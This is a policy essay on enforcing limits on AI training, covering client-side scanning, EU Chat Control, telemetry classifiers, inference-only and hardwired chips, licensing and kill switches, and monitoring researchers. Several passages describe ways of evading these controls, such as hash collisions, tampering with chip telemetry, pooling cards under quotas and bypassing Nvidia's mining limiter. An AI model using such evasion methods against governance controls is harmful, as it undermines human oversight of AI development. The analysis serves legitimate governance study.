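Monitoring software can check a home computer without anyone visiting the home. The nearest precedent is a plan Apple announced in August 2021 to find known images of child sexual abuse on its customers' phones. This method is called client-side scanning because the software runs on the user's own device rather than on a company's server.

An iPhone would have calculated a hash of each photograph before uploading it to iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Apple designed these hashes to stay the same if somebody resized or slightly altered a picture, unlike the hashes in data-centre checks, which change if a single bit does. The phone would have compared each hash with a list based on images supplied by child-protection organisations, then attached the result to the upload in encrypted form. Apple could have decrypted the results only after an account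 reached about 30 matches. An employee would then have looked at the matching pictures before Apple reported the account. The scan would not have covered photographs that people kept out of iCloud.

Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year. That figure depends heavily on the threshold of 30 matches. Apple assumed that an innocent photograph had a one-in-a-million chance of matching the list. A person with 10,000 photographs would then have 0.01 false matches on average, so 30 would practically never occur by chance. But this calculation is valid only if photographs match independently, and a family may have dozens of nearly identical pictures. It also doesn't cover images that somebody has deliberately made to match. Within two weeks of the announcement, researchers had extracted an early version of the hashing software from iPhones and produced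 unrelated images with the same hash. Apple replied that the final version would be different and that a second check on its servers would catch such images.

Critics worried more about the list, because the phone would receive only numbers and its owner could not tell whether they stood for abuse images or political posters. Apple promised to refuse governments that asked it to add other material, and to use only images that organisations in at least two countries had supplied. In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), fourteen computer-security experts argued that such promises offered little protection once a system for scanning private devices existed, because governments could order companies to expand it. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. One of its executives later wrote that scanning for one type of content would open the way to bulk surveillance.

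### The European Union's proposal

In May 2022, the European Commission proposed to make scanning compulsory in some cases. Under its draft regulation, which critics call "Chat Control", a court or independent authority could order a messaging service to scan its users' messages for images of child abuse or attempts to groom children. Mondaq's *Chat Control* says an order could last up to 24 months for images and 12 for grooming. Orders could also cover services with end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and recipient can read a message. Such a service would have to scan messages on the user's device before encrypting them.

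Many governments and members of the European Parliament objected. The Parliament voted in 2023 to exclude encrypted messages. Denmark, which was chairing the Council of member states, dropped compulsory orders in October 2025, and the Council adopted a position without them the next month. A critic quoted in *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) argues that this version would still press companies into "voluntary" scanning by rewarding those that agree and penalising those that refuse.

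A separate, temporary law had allowed voluntary scanning since 2021. It expired in April 2026, and the EU restored it in July with new limits, to run until April 2028. According to Kosmo's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz*, the new version excludes any content that a service encrypts end to end, has encrypted or will encrypt. The last case covers messages still waiting on the sender's device, so it rules out client-side scanning for encrypted services. Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"* notes that the earlier version permitted such scanning. The new version also requires a person to confirm matches that involve new images or possible grooming before the company reports them.

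Negotiators have not finished the permanent law. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, describes the main dispute as whether services may choose to scan all their users or must scan only suspects. Talks at the end of September produced no agreement on private chats, according to Rudl (2026) in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that by 1 December negotiators had provisionally left encrypted content out of the law but were still arguing about whether a judge must approve scanning. The next round was due on 8 December.

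After more than four years, then, the EU has not agreed on compulsory scanning even for a crime that almost everybody condemns.

### Recognising training on a personal machine

Scanning for abuse images, like screening DNA orders, relies on a list of known items, but every training run creates a new model that wouldn't be on the list. Software could look for copies of published models, but MIRI's draft allows people to keep those. To enforce a limit on training, the software would have to recognise training as it happens.

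A single calculation reveals little about what a program is doing. Neural networks multiply large tables of numbers, called matrices. Games multiply smaller ones to move and turn objects on the screen, and simulations of weather and molecules use matrices too. Some games also run a neural network to sharpen the picture. Software that looked only for matrix multiplication would therefore flag a large share of gamers.

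Over a longer period, training has a recognisable pattern. The chip runs the model forwards to make predictions, works backwards to calculate how each parameter should change, and then updates the parameters. The backward pass takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass, so training on a text takes about three times as much as running the model on it. During the update, the chip spends most of its time moving data in and out of memory, and its power use briefly dips.

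Researchers have used such patterns to classify what a chip is doing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) reports that some early classifiers used data-centre records to distinguish AI workloads with 95% accuracy. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), Rahman and Tajdari tested nine types of Nvidia graphics processor, including a laptop chip and two gaming cards. They collected nine readings that the chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second. Over about 1,400 runs, their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It recognised 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. A version developed and tested only on the laptop chip was 95.1% accurate.

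These results are impressive, but they come from a fairly small selection of programs. The non-AI work included graphics rendering, video processing, cryptocurrency mining and scientific calculations, but Rahman and Tajdari do not name any games. They included consumer chips to see whether the method worked on different hardware, and they note that most AI governance proposals do not cover such chips.

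The classifier also works on short stretches of activity, typically 30 seconds long. If it wrongly flagged 3.06% of them on a home computer used for four hours a day, it would raise about 15 false alarms daily. Software could avoid most of these by combining evidence over days or weeks, which would be soon enough because a fast gaming card would take about a year to perform 10²² FLOP.

A longer record would still not distinguish forbidden training from permitted training. Suppose that, of 100 million home computers, 100,000 lawfully train small models and 50,000 take part in a forbidden project. If the software classified each computer once at the measured error rates, it would flag about 3.2 million, of which only one in 65 would belong to the project. Even if it detected training perfectly, it would flag two lawful computers for every one in the project. To tell them apart, it would have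 to examine their files or find out which other machines they were working with.

Owners could also interfere with the readings. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, note that today's graphics processors provide little telemetry an outsider can trust, and that a resourceful owner can modify the processors. Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore depend on new hardware protections. In a data centre, inspectors could use their own instruments instead. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of an H200, a data-centre chip. They distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings, but tested only one chip. An inspector using this method would need physical access and probably a continuous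 presence on site, which is hardly possible in people's homes.

Power and temperature readings contain no photographs or messages, so monitoring them is much less intrusive than opening files. They still show when somebody uses the computer and roughly what for. Very detailed physical measurements may show more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that reconstructed users' text from activity inside certain AI models.

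### Anti-cheat software and compulsion

Millions of people already accept close monitoring of their computers to play online games. Riot Games requires *Valorant* players to install a program called Vanguard. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can reach almost everything on the machine. This part starts when the computer does, even if the owner doesn't plan to play, and looks for cheating programs and attempts to interfere with the game. On newer versions of Windows, Riot also requires security features that help show that nobody has altered the system during start-up, somewhat like attestation in a data centre.

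Some players objected when Riot introduced Vanguard in 2020, but the game became popular anyway. Many people evidently accept deep access to their computers if they get something they want in return. Players can also remove the software, choose another game or keep their private files on a different machine. If the software makes a mistake, a player usually loses only a game account.

These programs carry risks even when people consent to them. In 2013, an employee of the gaming league ESEA secretly used its anti-cheat program to mine bitcoin on players' graphics cards. In 2022, the security company Trend Micro reported that criminals had used an anti-cheat component from *Genshin Impact* to disable antivirus software. Game companies have also not eliminated cheating, despite their access to the kernel and strong commercial reasons to try.

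A government enforcing a limit on AI could not rely on volunteers, because anyone running a forbidden project would decline. It would have to require the software on every computer, including those of journalists and lawyers, and forbid owners to remove it or to install an operating system without it. A false alarm could send police to an innocent person's home. The government would also face constitutional limits that do not apply to a game company. American law requires online services to report abuse images they find, but not to search for them. If the government ordered a company to search, judges could treat the company as its agent and apply the Fourth Amendment.

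No American court has ruled on compulsory monitoring of all home computers. A government would probably defend it under the "special needs" doctrine. As the U.S. Supreme Court explains in *Patel*, the doctrine can allow searches without a warrant if warrants are impracticable and the main purpose differs from ordinary crime control. The court has used it to uphold drug tests for railway workers. Preventing a catastrophe might count as a special need, but permanent monitoring inside every home is far more intrusive than a drug test at work. After *Chatrie*, the government would also find it hard to argue that it was collecting too little data for the monitoring to count as a search.

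The European Court of Human Rights has already considered a measure that weakened everybody's privacy to investigate a few people. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the Russian security service had ordered the messaging company Telegram to help decrypt six terrorism suspects' messages. Telegram replied that it could do so only by weakening encryption for all its users. The court found such a requirement disproportionate and a violation of Article 8. A government could answer that a superintelligence is a greater danger than six suspects, and that power readings disclose less than messages do. The second argument would no longer apply once the software had to open files to tell a student's model from a forbidden one.

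## Chips designed so that they cannot be used for restricted training

Manufacturers could make home searches and monitoring software unnecessary by selling chips that owners cannot use for restricted training. But designers have to get the chip right before the factory makes it, and a new design does not affect the computers people already own.

### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause" in the training of frontier models, the most capable AI models. Factories would stop making chips that can train such models and make inference-only chips instead. People could still use existing AI models. The statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, who co-wrote the paper, told Nautilus that the pause might last about ten years.

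The plan relies on the same narrow supply chain that makes chips easy to track. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, note that each of ASML's most advanced machines travels in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes. They also note that ASML depends on one German firm, Zeiss, for the mirrors. A few governments could therefore control what the factories produce. The plan assumes that the United States and China each want to pause, but only if they can confirm that the other has paused too.

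Governments would register older chips, check that they were not training anything, and phase them out as factories produced enough inference-only chips. Fithian expects owners to be easy to find, because a business that buys $10 million of computers reports the purchase to the tax authorities to claim a deduction. He acknowledges that the software and instruments for checking the old chips are unfinished. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a stopgap that needs no new chips: requiring companies to use all their compute for inference, which auditors would still have to verify.

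Eichengreen and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to detect somebody training a small model on a single computer. They can accept this because they want to stop models well beyond OpenAI's Astra, and training those would take hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years. Fithian estimates that Astra itself took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months. This concession benefits households, since a government that tolerates small training runs has no reason to search homes for them. MIRI could not make the same concession so easily, because its ban starts at a run that 16 H100s could complete in two years.

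The op-ed, which Mint published in English, says a pause could last "a decade or more", depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. This condition matters a great deal. If a model takes 100,000 chips today and the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years the same model takes

100,000 / r^t

chips running for the same time. At r = 3, the estimate used earlier, two chips would be enough after ten years. Even a run ten times as large would take only 17. At r = 1.2, the same model would still take about 16,000 chips after ten years, and the larger run about 160,000. A pause would slow progress in training methods, since researchers test new methods by training models, but nobody knows by how much. A ten-year pause looks plausible to me only if r falls close to the lower figure.

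Stopping production also addresses a problem with pauses that let the supply of chips grow. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an agreement between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Even if the cost of monitoring is halved, cooperation in the model stays worthwhile only until month 31.8, about halfway through the five-year pause in *Plan A*. Under a hardwired pause, the stock of chips that can train frontier models would shrink instead. A secret stockpile from before the agreement would still be dangerous, and Eichengreen and colleagues say the pause might fail without a thorough census of old chips.

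Eichengreen and colleagues also warn that governments may lose patience, and that companies that already own frontier models would face no new competitors and could charge high prices unless regulators stopped them. Scientists would also lose access to training, so the paper proposes internationally run "preserves" where researchers could use training chips for declared work that others can inspect.

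### What an inference-only chip leaves out

Holliday describes an inference-only chip as one that restricts the operations needed for training and specialises in those needed for inference. The difficulty is that the two kinds of work overlap. In one layer of a model, the chip multiplies an input x by a matrix of weights W to get an output y:

y = Wx.

Inference repeats this for each layer. Training also has to work out how to change the weights. Let g be a list of numbers that shows how the model's error would change if each part of y changed. The chip then calculates Wᵀg, which carries the error back to the previous layer, and gxᵀ, which shows how each weight in this layer contributed to it. Finally it updates the weights,

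W ← W − η gxᵀ,

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. (Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped.) Calculating Wᵀg and gxᵀ takes the same kind of multiplication as inference, so a chip that can multiply any two matrices can also run the backward pass.

The AI processor in Apple's phones and laptops shows how little protection a missing operation gives. According to *Apple Neural Engine* (2026), the processor has no built-in operation for calculating these gradients, and Apple's own software sends the backward pass to another processor. But the paper describes how to build a backward pass, at some loss of efficiency, from operations meant for inference. Apple was not trying to prevent training, however.

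Designers who want to prevent training can use other differences between training and inference. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, explains that training needs more memory, because the chip has to keep intermediate results and extra data for updating the weights. Training is also more sensitive to rounding errors. A chip with little writable memory that calculates only with numbers a few bits long would therefore train badly. However, engineers are finding ways to train with shorter numbers. DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely with 8-bit numbers.

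*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of inference-only chips as medium and expects them to take one to four years. It warns that people could probably adapt some of today's specialised inference chips for training easily, while others may already be unsuitable for training because they perform operations in a rigid order. To reassure a rival state, a chip has to be designed to be so bad at training that even a large number of them together would be no use for it.

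How much a chip's remaining ability to train matters depends on the limit being enforced. Suppose an inference-only chip can train at 1% of the speed of an H100. A data centre with 100,000 of them would then train as fast as 1,000 H100s. It would need 16 years for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the scale of the largest models of 2025, but only 12 days for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which MIRI would ban. To hold 100,000 chips to the training speed of 16 H100s, designers would have to make each one about 6,000 times slower than an H100 at training.

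The surest way to prevent training is to make the weights impossible to change. In February 2026, the Canadian company Taalas launched HC1, a chip with one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, built into its circuits. AI Central's *Hardwired* reports the company's claim that HC1 generates about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200. Nobody had independently tested the claim when the article appeared. The card uses about 200 watts and needs no high-bandwidth memory. Taalas spent only $30 million on research and development before the launch, according to The Next Platform (2026).

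China has comparable research. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), co-written by staff of the Chinese chip company Cambricon, proposes fixing a language model's weights in the hardware. Having this research in both countries could help an agreement, since neither would have to depend on the other for such chips.

A hardwired chip is fast because it does not have to fetch the weights from memory, but its owner has to buy a new chip to get a new model. Few companies want to do that while models improve every few months. Eichengreen and colleagues expect demand for hardwired chips to rise during a pause, when a model would stay current for years. HC1 is a very large chip with room for only 8 billion parameters, so a model with 400 billion would take about 50 chips at the same density. Nobody could fix a dangerous flaw in a hardwired model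 simply by replacing its weights.

HC1 has some writable memory for the conversation and for adapters, small add-ons that adjust a model's behaviour without changing its main weights. Somebody could train an adapter on other hardware and load it onto the chip, so even a hardwired model is not completely fixed.

### What people can still do with inference

AI could still become more capable under a ban on training chips. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how developers can get better results from a model by using more compute when it runs, for example by having it reason at length or try a problem many times. If a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, and a program can recognise a correct answer, a hundred attempts give an 87% chance of solving it. A model trained below a legal threshold may then perform as well as one trained above it.

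Inference is also a growing part of training, as IFP's *The H20 Problem* points out. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a program scores them, and the developer trains the model to write more like the best ones. Writing the answers is ordinary inference. If this took 80% of the compute in a training run, a developer could do it on lawful inference-only chips and would need only a fifth as many training chips, which would be easier to hide.

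American export policy has had a similar problem. Nvidia designed its H20 chip for China to meet limits that were aimed mainly at training. It has about 15% of the H100's rated speed but plenty of fast memory, which suits inference. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argued that the controls did not account for how important inference was becoming. The H20 can also train models, though more slowly, so it is a poor template for an inference-only chip.

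*Mutable Inference* (2026) proposes a chip that learns while it answers questions. Its arithmetic units are often idle for short periods during inference, so the chip uses them for learning and stops as soon as a user's request needs them. A treaty that allowed any chip sold for inference would allow this one. The treaty would have to define inference chips by what they can do, whatever the manufacturer calls them.

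The hardwired pause proposal also suggests that chips could refuse to run any model that has not passed safety tests. This would block secretly trained models, but also many lawful ones. *The Closing Window* (2026) would leave inference unrestricted as long as existing models are not catastrophically dangerous. If a catastrophically dangerous model appeared, the paper would have governments either look for forbidden uses or restrict chips to approved models. They would also move even small clusters that could run that model into monitored buildings. On home computers, a list of approved models would limit which AI people could use in private, although no information about their use would have to leave the machine.

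### Rules that the chip enforces

The restriction on an inference-only chip is permanent, whereas a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would let states agree on a rule and change it later. Each AI chip would share a sealed casing with a small second processor. Data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which would check them against the rule. If the rule capped training at 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, the processor would keep a running total of the computation used to train each model and stop the run at the cap. If somebody opened the casing, the device would erase its secret keys and stop working.

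The designs would be public, so that a company or a foreign government could look for hidden functions. Whoever checks the design would also have to confirm that the device in the data centre matches it, which is hard when a manufacturer can sabotage a chip invisibly. Several parties would have to sign any change to the rule with their own keys. The device would only need to send out a signed statement that the chip had followed the rule. FlexHEGs are at the research stage, and each chip would need extra hardware and a casing that can withstand a determined attack by its owner.

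A simpler restriction would limit the links between chips. During training, chips have to share their results after every step, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* notes. For a model with 70 billion parameters, those results come to about 140 gigabytes per step at 16 bits per parameter. An H100's fast links can move that much in about 0.16 seconds, whereas a 25-gigabit-per-second connection takes 45 seconds. Manufacturers could let each chip use its fast links only with a fixed group of others, perhaps eight or sixteen. Such a group could run a large model for customers, but many groups would work poorly together on a huge training run.

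*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global "pause button" that includes limits on the links between chips and a cap on the number of operations. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also discusses limiting the size of training clusters, and notes that smaller training runs and inference could continue. The restriction works without sending data to anyone. But it becomes less effective as developers find ways to train with less communication between chips, and they have already reduced communication enough to train a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet.

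Remote halting lets an outside party stop a chip. In a simple version, the chip shuts down when it receives a signed command, but its owner can block the command by disconnecting the chip from the network. Most designs therefore use a licence that expires, and the chip stops when the licence runs out. Engineers could add a basic form of this licensing through firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, on some existing chips that have the necessary security hardware. A stronger design would spread thousands of small security blocks across a new chip. Each would check the licence separately and prevent essential operations without a current one, so an attacker could not succeed by disabling just one block.

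An expiry date alone would not enforce a cap. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run that MIRI would ban about three hours after receiving a 30-day licence. The licence would also have to limit the number of operations, or inspectors would have to check the work before renewing the licence.

Deciding who signs the licences is harder. If the United States signs alone, it can shut down China's AI by letting the licences expire. If both governments must sign, either can still stop the other's chips by refusing. If the chips instead run until they receive a shutdown command signed by both governments, neither can halt the other's chips alone, but a government that cheats can block the command by refusing to sign. Negotiators could require signatures from, say, three of five countries, but each side would still have to trust some of the others.

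| Mechanism | Readiness | Main cost | Who holds the keys | What leaves the device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference-only chip | 1–4 years | New designs, and replacing old chips | Nobody, unless it accepts only approved models | Nothing |
| Chip with one model built in | First product in 2026 | A new chip for each new model | Nobody | Nothing |
| Limit on links | Needs new chips or modified servers | Slower work across many chips | Nobody, if the group is permanent | Nothing |
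| FlexHEG | Research stage | Extra processor and sealed casing for each chip | The parties to the agreement, jointly | A signed statement that the chip kept the rule |
| Expiring licence | Firmware soonest, secure version needs new chips | Working chips stop if renewal fails | Whoever signs the licences | The chip's identity and a request for renewal |

### Licences and limits on a home computer

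The mechanisms that hold no keys are the easiest to apply at home because they need no outside contact. However, limiting the links between chips would achieve very little there. A single gaming card has nothing to link to, and Nvidia left the connector for its fast links off the gaming cards it introduced in 2022. Volunteers who pool their cards connect them over the internet, which a government could not slow down without disrupting video calls and streamed films.

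A licence would affect owners of home computers more. The computer would have to contact a server regularly to renew it, which would show that the computer was still in use and, from its internet address, roughly where it was. A computer kept offline for privacy would stop working. Even if only one renewal in 10,000 failed each month, 10,000 of 100 million home computers would stop.

The chip could instead count its own operations and slow down after reaching a yearly quota. A fast gaming card running continuously performs about 10²² operations in a year, and someone playing four hours a day uses at most a sixth of that. A quota of 5 × 10²¹ operations would therefore not affect the player, but a group could evade it by using 200 such cards, which could together perform 10²⁴ operations in a year while each stayed within its quota. Buyers of cold medicine evaded the limit on pseudoephedrine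 in the same way.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia has already tried to stop people from using gaming cards for one kind of calculation. New graphics cards were scarce early in 2021, partly because people were buying them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. In February, Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that recognised Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half. The company wanted to keep the cards for gamers and sell separate processors to miners.

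Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally published a driver (the software that operates the card) that removed the restriction. In May, it put a revised limiter on several other cards. By August, a mining program had raised the restricted cards from about half to about 70% of their full mining speed, and in May 2022, about a year after the revised limiter appeared, another program restored full speed. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, so the limiter no longer had a purpose.

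Ethereum mining should have been easy to restrict because every miner performed the same well-known calculation, whereas AI developers can train in many ways and change their programs whenever they like. The card was also fully able to mine, so its owner regained that ability whenever the limiter misidentified what the card was doing. The limiter is therefore strong evidence against software restrictions on capable chips, but much weaker evidence against chips that lack the hardware for training, because an owner cannot restore circuits that were never built. It also shows how quickly many people will work on bypassing a restriction when success earns them money.

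### Nvidia's objection to kill switches

In August 2025, David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, said that its chips do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors. American politicians had proposed tracking exported chips, and China's internet regulator had just summoned the company to explain suspected security risks in its H20 chip. Reber argued mainly that hackers and hostile states could also exploit a built-in way to disable a chip. Hospitals and banks rely on these processors, and a flaw in the hardware may be impossible to repair. He rejected the comparison with phones that can be wiped remotely, because the phone's owner chooses and controls that feature.

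He also cited the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls. The government kept copies of the keys so that investigators could listen to calls with legal permission. In 1994 a researcher found a way to bypass the feature that gave investigators access. Few people bought the chip, and the government abandoned it.

Supporters of chip controls can answer part of this. The design of a licence system could be published, unlike a secret backdoor, and a licence need not give anyone access to the data on the chip. Owners already depend on the manufacturer's keys, because chips accept firmware that the manufacturer has signed. The mining limiter is also awkward for Nvidia, because the company chose to restrict cards that its customers had bought, although the limiter could not shut a card down remotely.

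Publishing the design does not answer the objection about concentrated power, because anyone who stole the licensing keys, or forced their holders to cooperate, could still stop all of a country's AI chips at once. Splitting the keys makes theft harder but leaves the halting function in place. I find Reber's argument persuasive against remote halting of home computers, where the security benefit is small and very many people are exposed. It is weak against inference-only chips or permanent limits on links, because these have no remote command or key that could be misused.

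### Consumer chips that cannot train

According to the report on *Plan A* in Astral Codex Ten, governments might eventually require manufacturers to make consumer chips unsuitable for training. A useful computer can't be built to block training completely, because its main processor can perform any calculation, including the ones above, given enough time. Graphics processors also need flexible arithmetic, since game developers keep inventing new effects. Manufacturers could still restrict the fast matrix circuits to inference, or limit how much memory those circuits can write to. Games that use a neural network to sharpen the picture would keep working.

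People have lawful reasons to train models at home. Students learn by training small ones, artists adapt image generators to their own style, and a person with a speech impairment may need to train a speech recogniser on their own voice. *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs* (2026) describes a system that does this kind of training on a phone's AI processor. It pauses when the battery reaches 40 °C and resumes once the phone has cooled.

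The system trains only an adapter. If one layer's weights form a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, full training adjusts all 16.8 million. An adapter keeps those numbers fixed and adds the product of two narrow tables, each typically 4,096 by 8. The system then trains only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

The phone's owner can therefore adapt a model to private messages without sending them to anyone. If a rule meant to protect homes from inspection kept new phones from doing this, the owner would have to give up the feature or lose privacy in another way, by uploading the messages to a company's data centre.

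Slowing training down might be a reasonable compromise, but it would greatly delay small projects. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on ten million tokens of the owner's text takes about an hour and a half on a fast gaming card. If new cards trained a hundred times more slowly, it would take six days. That job uses less than a five-thousandth of the compute at which MIRI's draft begins to require approval. A counter that allowed small amounts of fast training would help such users, but as with any quota, people could get around it by pooling their cards.

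The redesign could make inference more private. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) proposes cartridges that would each have one model built in and plug into an ordinary computer through USB or a similar connection. A family could ask a cartridge about an illness or a debt without any company keeping a record of the conversation. However, the government could not recall the cartridges if the model later turned out to be dangerous.

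Replacing home computers would be slow. Suppose that people keep a computer for six years on average, and that its chance of failing or being thrown away in a given year doesn't depend on its age. The share of old machines still in use after t years is then e^(−t/6), which is 43% after five years and 19% after ten. *Plan A*'s pause would run from 2035 to 2040, but its trigger for redesigning consumer chips might not be met until the mid-2030s, so nearly half of the old machines could still be in use when the pause ended.

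On these assumptions, the number of old machines falls by about 15% a year. At r = 3, the number needed to train a given model falls by 67% a year, so each year the remaining machines could train a more capable model than the whole stock could the year before. The two rates are about equal at r = 1.2. Redesigned chips would therefore reduce the danger only if progress in training methods almost stopped or if governments also removed old machines.

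Governments could buy back old gaming cards. If 20 million were worth collecting, buying them at $500 each would cost $10 billion. Owners who wanted to train models would be the most likely to refuse, and second-hand prices would rise as the supply of capable cards shrank. Making it a crime to keep an old card would bring back the home searches that the new design was supposed to avoid. Governments could also ask manufacturers to restrict old cards through a driver update, but owners could decline to install it and, judging by the mining limiter, a workaround would probably appear soon.

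## Verifying limits on research, which needs little hardware

Redesigned chips and size thresholds become less useful as training methods improve, so MIRI's draft treaty also restricts research. The ban would spare most households the home monitoring that Scher and colleagues call morally undesirable, but inspectors would have to find out what particular people are studying, writing and teaching.

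### What the ban covers

The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- ways to spread training over many sites or evade the limits on compute;
- better ways to manufacture AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Researchers could still work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis. The ban covers approaches to AI beyond today's neural networks, since another approach might need far fewer chips. It could also extend to consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently.

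The treaty's technical body would decide which restricted research is "controlled", meaning allowed under monitoring, and which is banned. States could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research, and would have to punish people who did it. The body's head could move the boundary in an emergency, just as they could move the cluster threshold, so a lawful project might become an offence while somebody was working on it. Scher and colleagues themselves call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea".

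In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) guesses that criminal penalties and lost investment would cut effort on such research to 1–10% of its former level. He calls the figure speculative. If progress fell in proportion to effort, a cut to 10% would reduce the yearly efficiency gain from 3 times to 3^0.1, or about 1.12 times. A fast gaming card would then cross MIRI's cluster threshold after 35 years instead of three and a half. But researchers often duplicate each other's work, so progress may fall less than effort. If it fell only with the square root of effort, the card would cross the threshold after 11 years.

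### Experiments on a few chips

Inspectors would have trouble finding people who continued restricted research. Scher cites a study by his colleague Peter Barnett of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of them with less than eight H100s' worth of computing capacity, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total. Eight H100s can perform that many operations in a day and a half, and a fast gaming card can do so in about five weeks if it has enough memory. The draft requires approval for training runs starting at ten times that total. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of this size.

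Researchers often need larger experiments, which are easier to detect. Many ideas that work in a small model fail in a big one, and several of the most important innovations bring different benefits at different scales. A secret group could therefore invent methods with little hardware but would need a large cluster to learn which ones help large models.

### A list of approved techniques

The draft uses this need for large clusters to catch forbidden research. Training runs above 10²² FLOP would be allowed to use only techniques on an approved list. An unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had broken the research ban. This check adds little intrusion because inspectors already review the code and data for these runs.

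Companies would still worry about their secrets. Scher suggests that an AI system could review the code and tell human inspectors only whether it breaks the rules. The inspectors would have to confirm that the system reviewed the code that actually ran, and that nobody had tricked it.

The list does not apply to smaller runs, and nobody can check whether a secret data centre follows it. It also does not cover better ways of prompting a finished model, since these involve no training. Scher and colleagues want the technical body to watch for new prompting methods, because one could make an old model perform much better.

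### Interviewing and monitoring researchers

The other checks depend on knowing who could do the research. Scher and colleagues give estimates for several groups:

| Group | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| People critical to developing the leading models | Hundreds |
| Technical staff of the top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
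| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

The figure of 5,000 comes from adding up the contributors named in reports on six models, 2,708 in total, and allowing for companies that publish no such list. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable overall estimate of how many researchers matter. That estimate is plausible for people who could improve the leading models today, but less reliable for a ban lasting decades, because other people could learn the same skills in that time from papers that are already public.

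Under the draft, each state would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers working near the banned areas. American and Chinese officials could interview these researchers, whose own governments would watch for misconduct. They could also track where former AI researchers work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher adds harsher options, such as putting monitoring software on work computers and having staff work in secure offices without their phones.

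Interviews work only if the interviewer can tell who is lying. Suppose officials question 50,000 researchers, of whom 50 are breaking the ban. A lie detector that catches 80% of violators and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else would flag 40 violators and about 5,000 innocent people. Scher notes that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening, but thinks even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. Officials might then search the messages and bank records of those 5,000 innocent people.

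Governments can also keep track of researchers by employing them. The International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994, gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills to other countries. An AI ban would put many specialists out of work, and a salary, unlike an interview, would give them a reason to stay in contact with the authorities.

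### Whistleblowers

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective way to find secret projects. The draft would forbid retaliation against people who report violations and cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped them. States would have to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and the technical body would accept anonymous reports. Scher and colleagues say that nuclear inspectors have no comparable protection for their informants.

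Whistleblowing works better against large projects. If each participant independently has a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance that at least one of them reports it that year is 99% for a project of 500 people, 63% for 100 people and 5% for five.

Rewards might improve these odds. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects in penalties, and Scher says it has paid them over $2 billion since 2010. A secret research project may have no money to collect, so governments would probably have to pay the rewards themselves. Scher and colleagues treat payment as optional because states may see it as bribing their citizens to betray them. A large reward could also tempt someone to accuse an innocent colleague.

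### Intelligence and challenge inspections

The draft relies heavily on the intelligence agencies of member states. It forbids governments from interfering with each other's satellites and other remote surveillance, provided the surveillance complies with international law. The United States and China would each run an independent verification effort, and the technical body would have to give both everything it received or produced.

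The rule that the technical body may not withhold anything from the two governments is bad for the researchers' privacy. Notes of an interview with an American engineer could reach Chinese intelligence, and notes on a Chinese engineer could reach the CIA. The rule also conflicts with another article, which asks officials to keep as much sensitive information about individuals as possible out of their reports. Negotiators would need to settle which takes priority.

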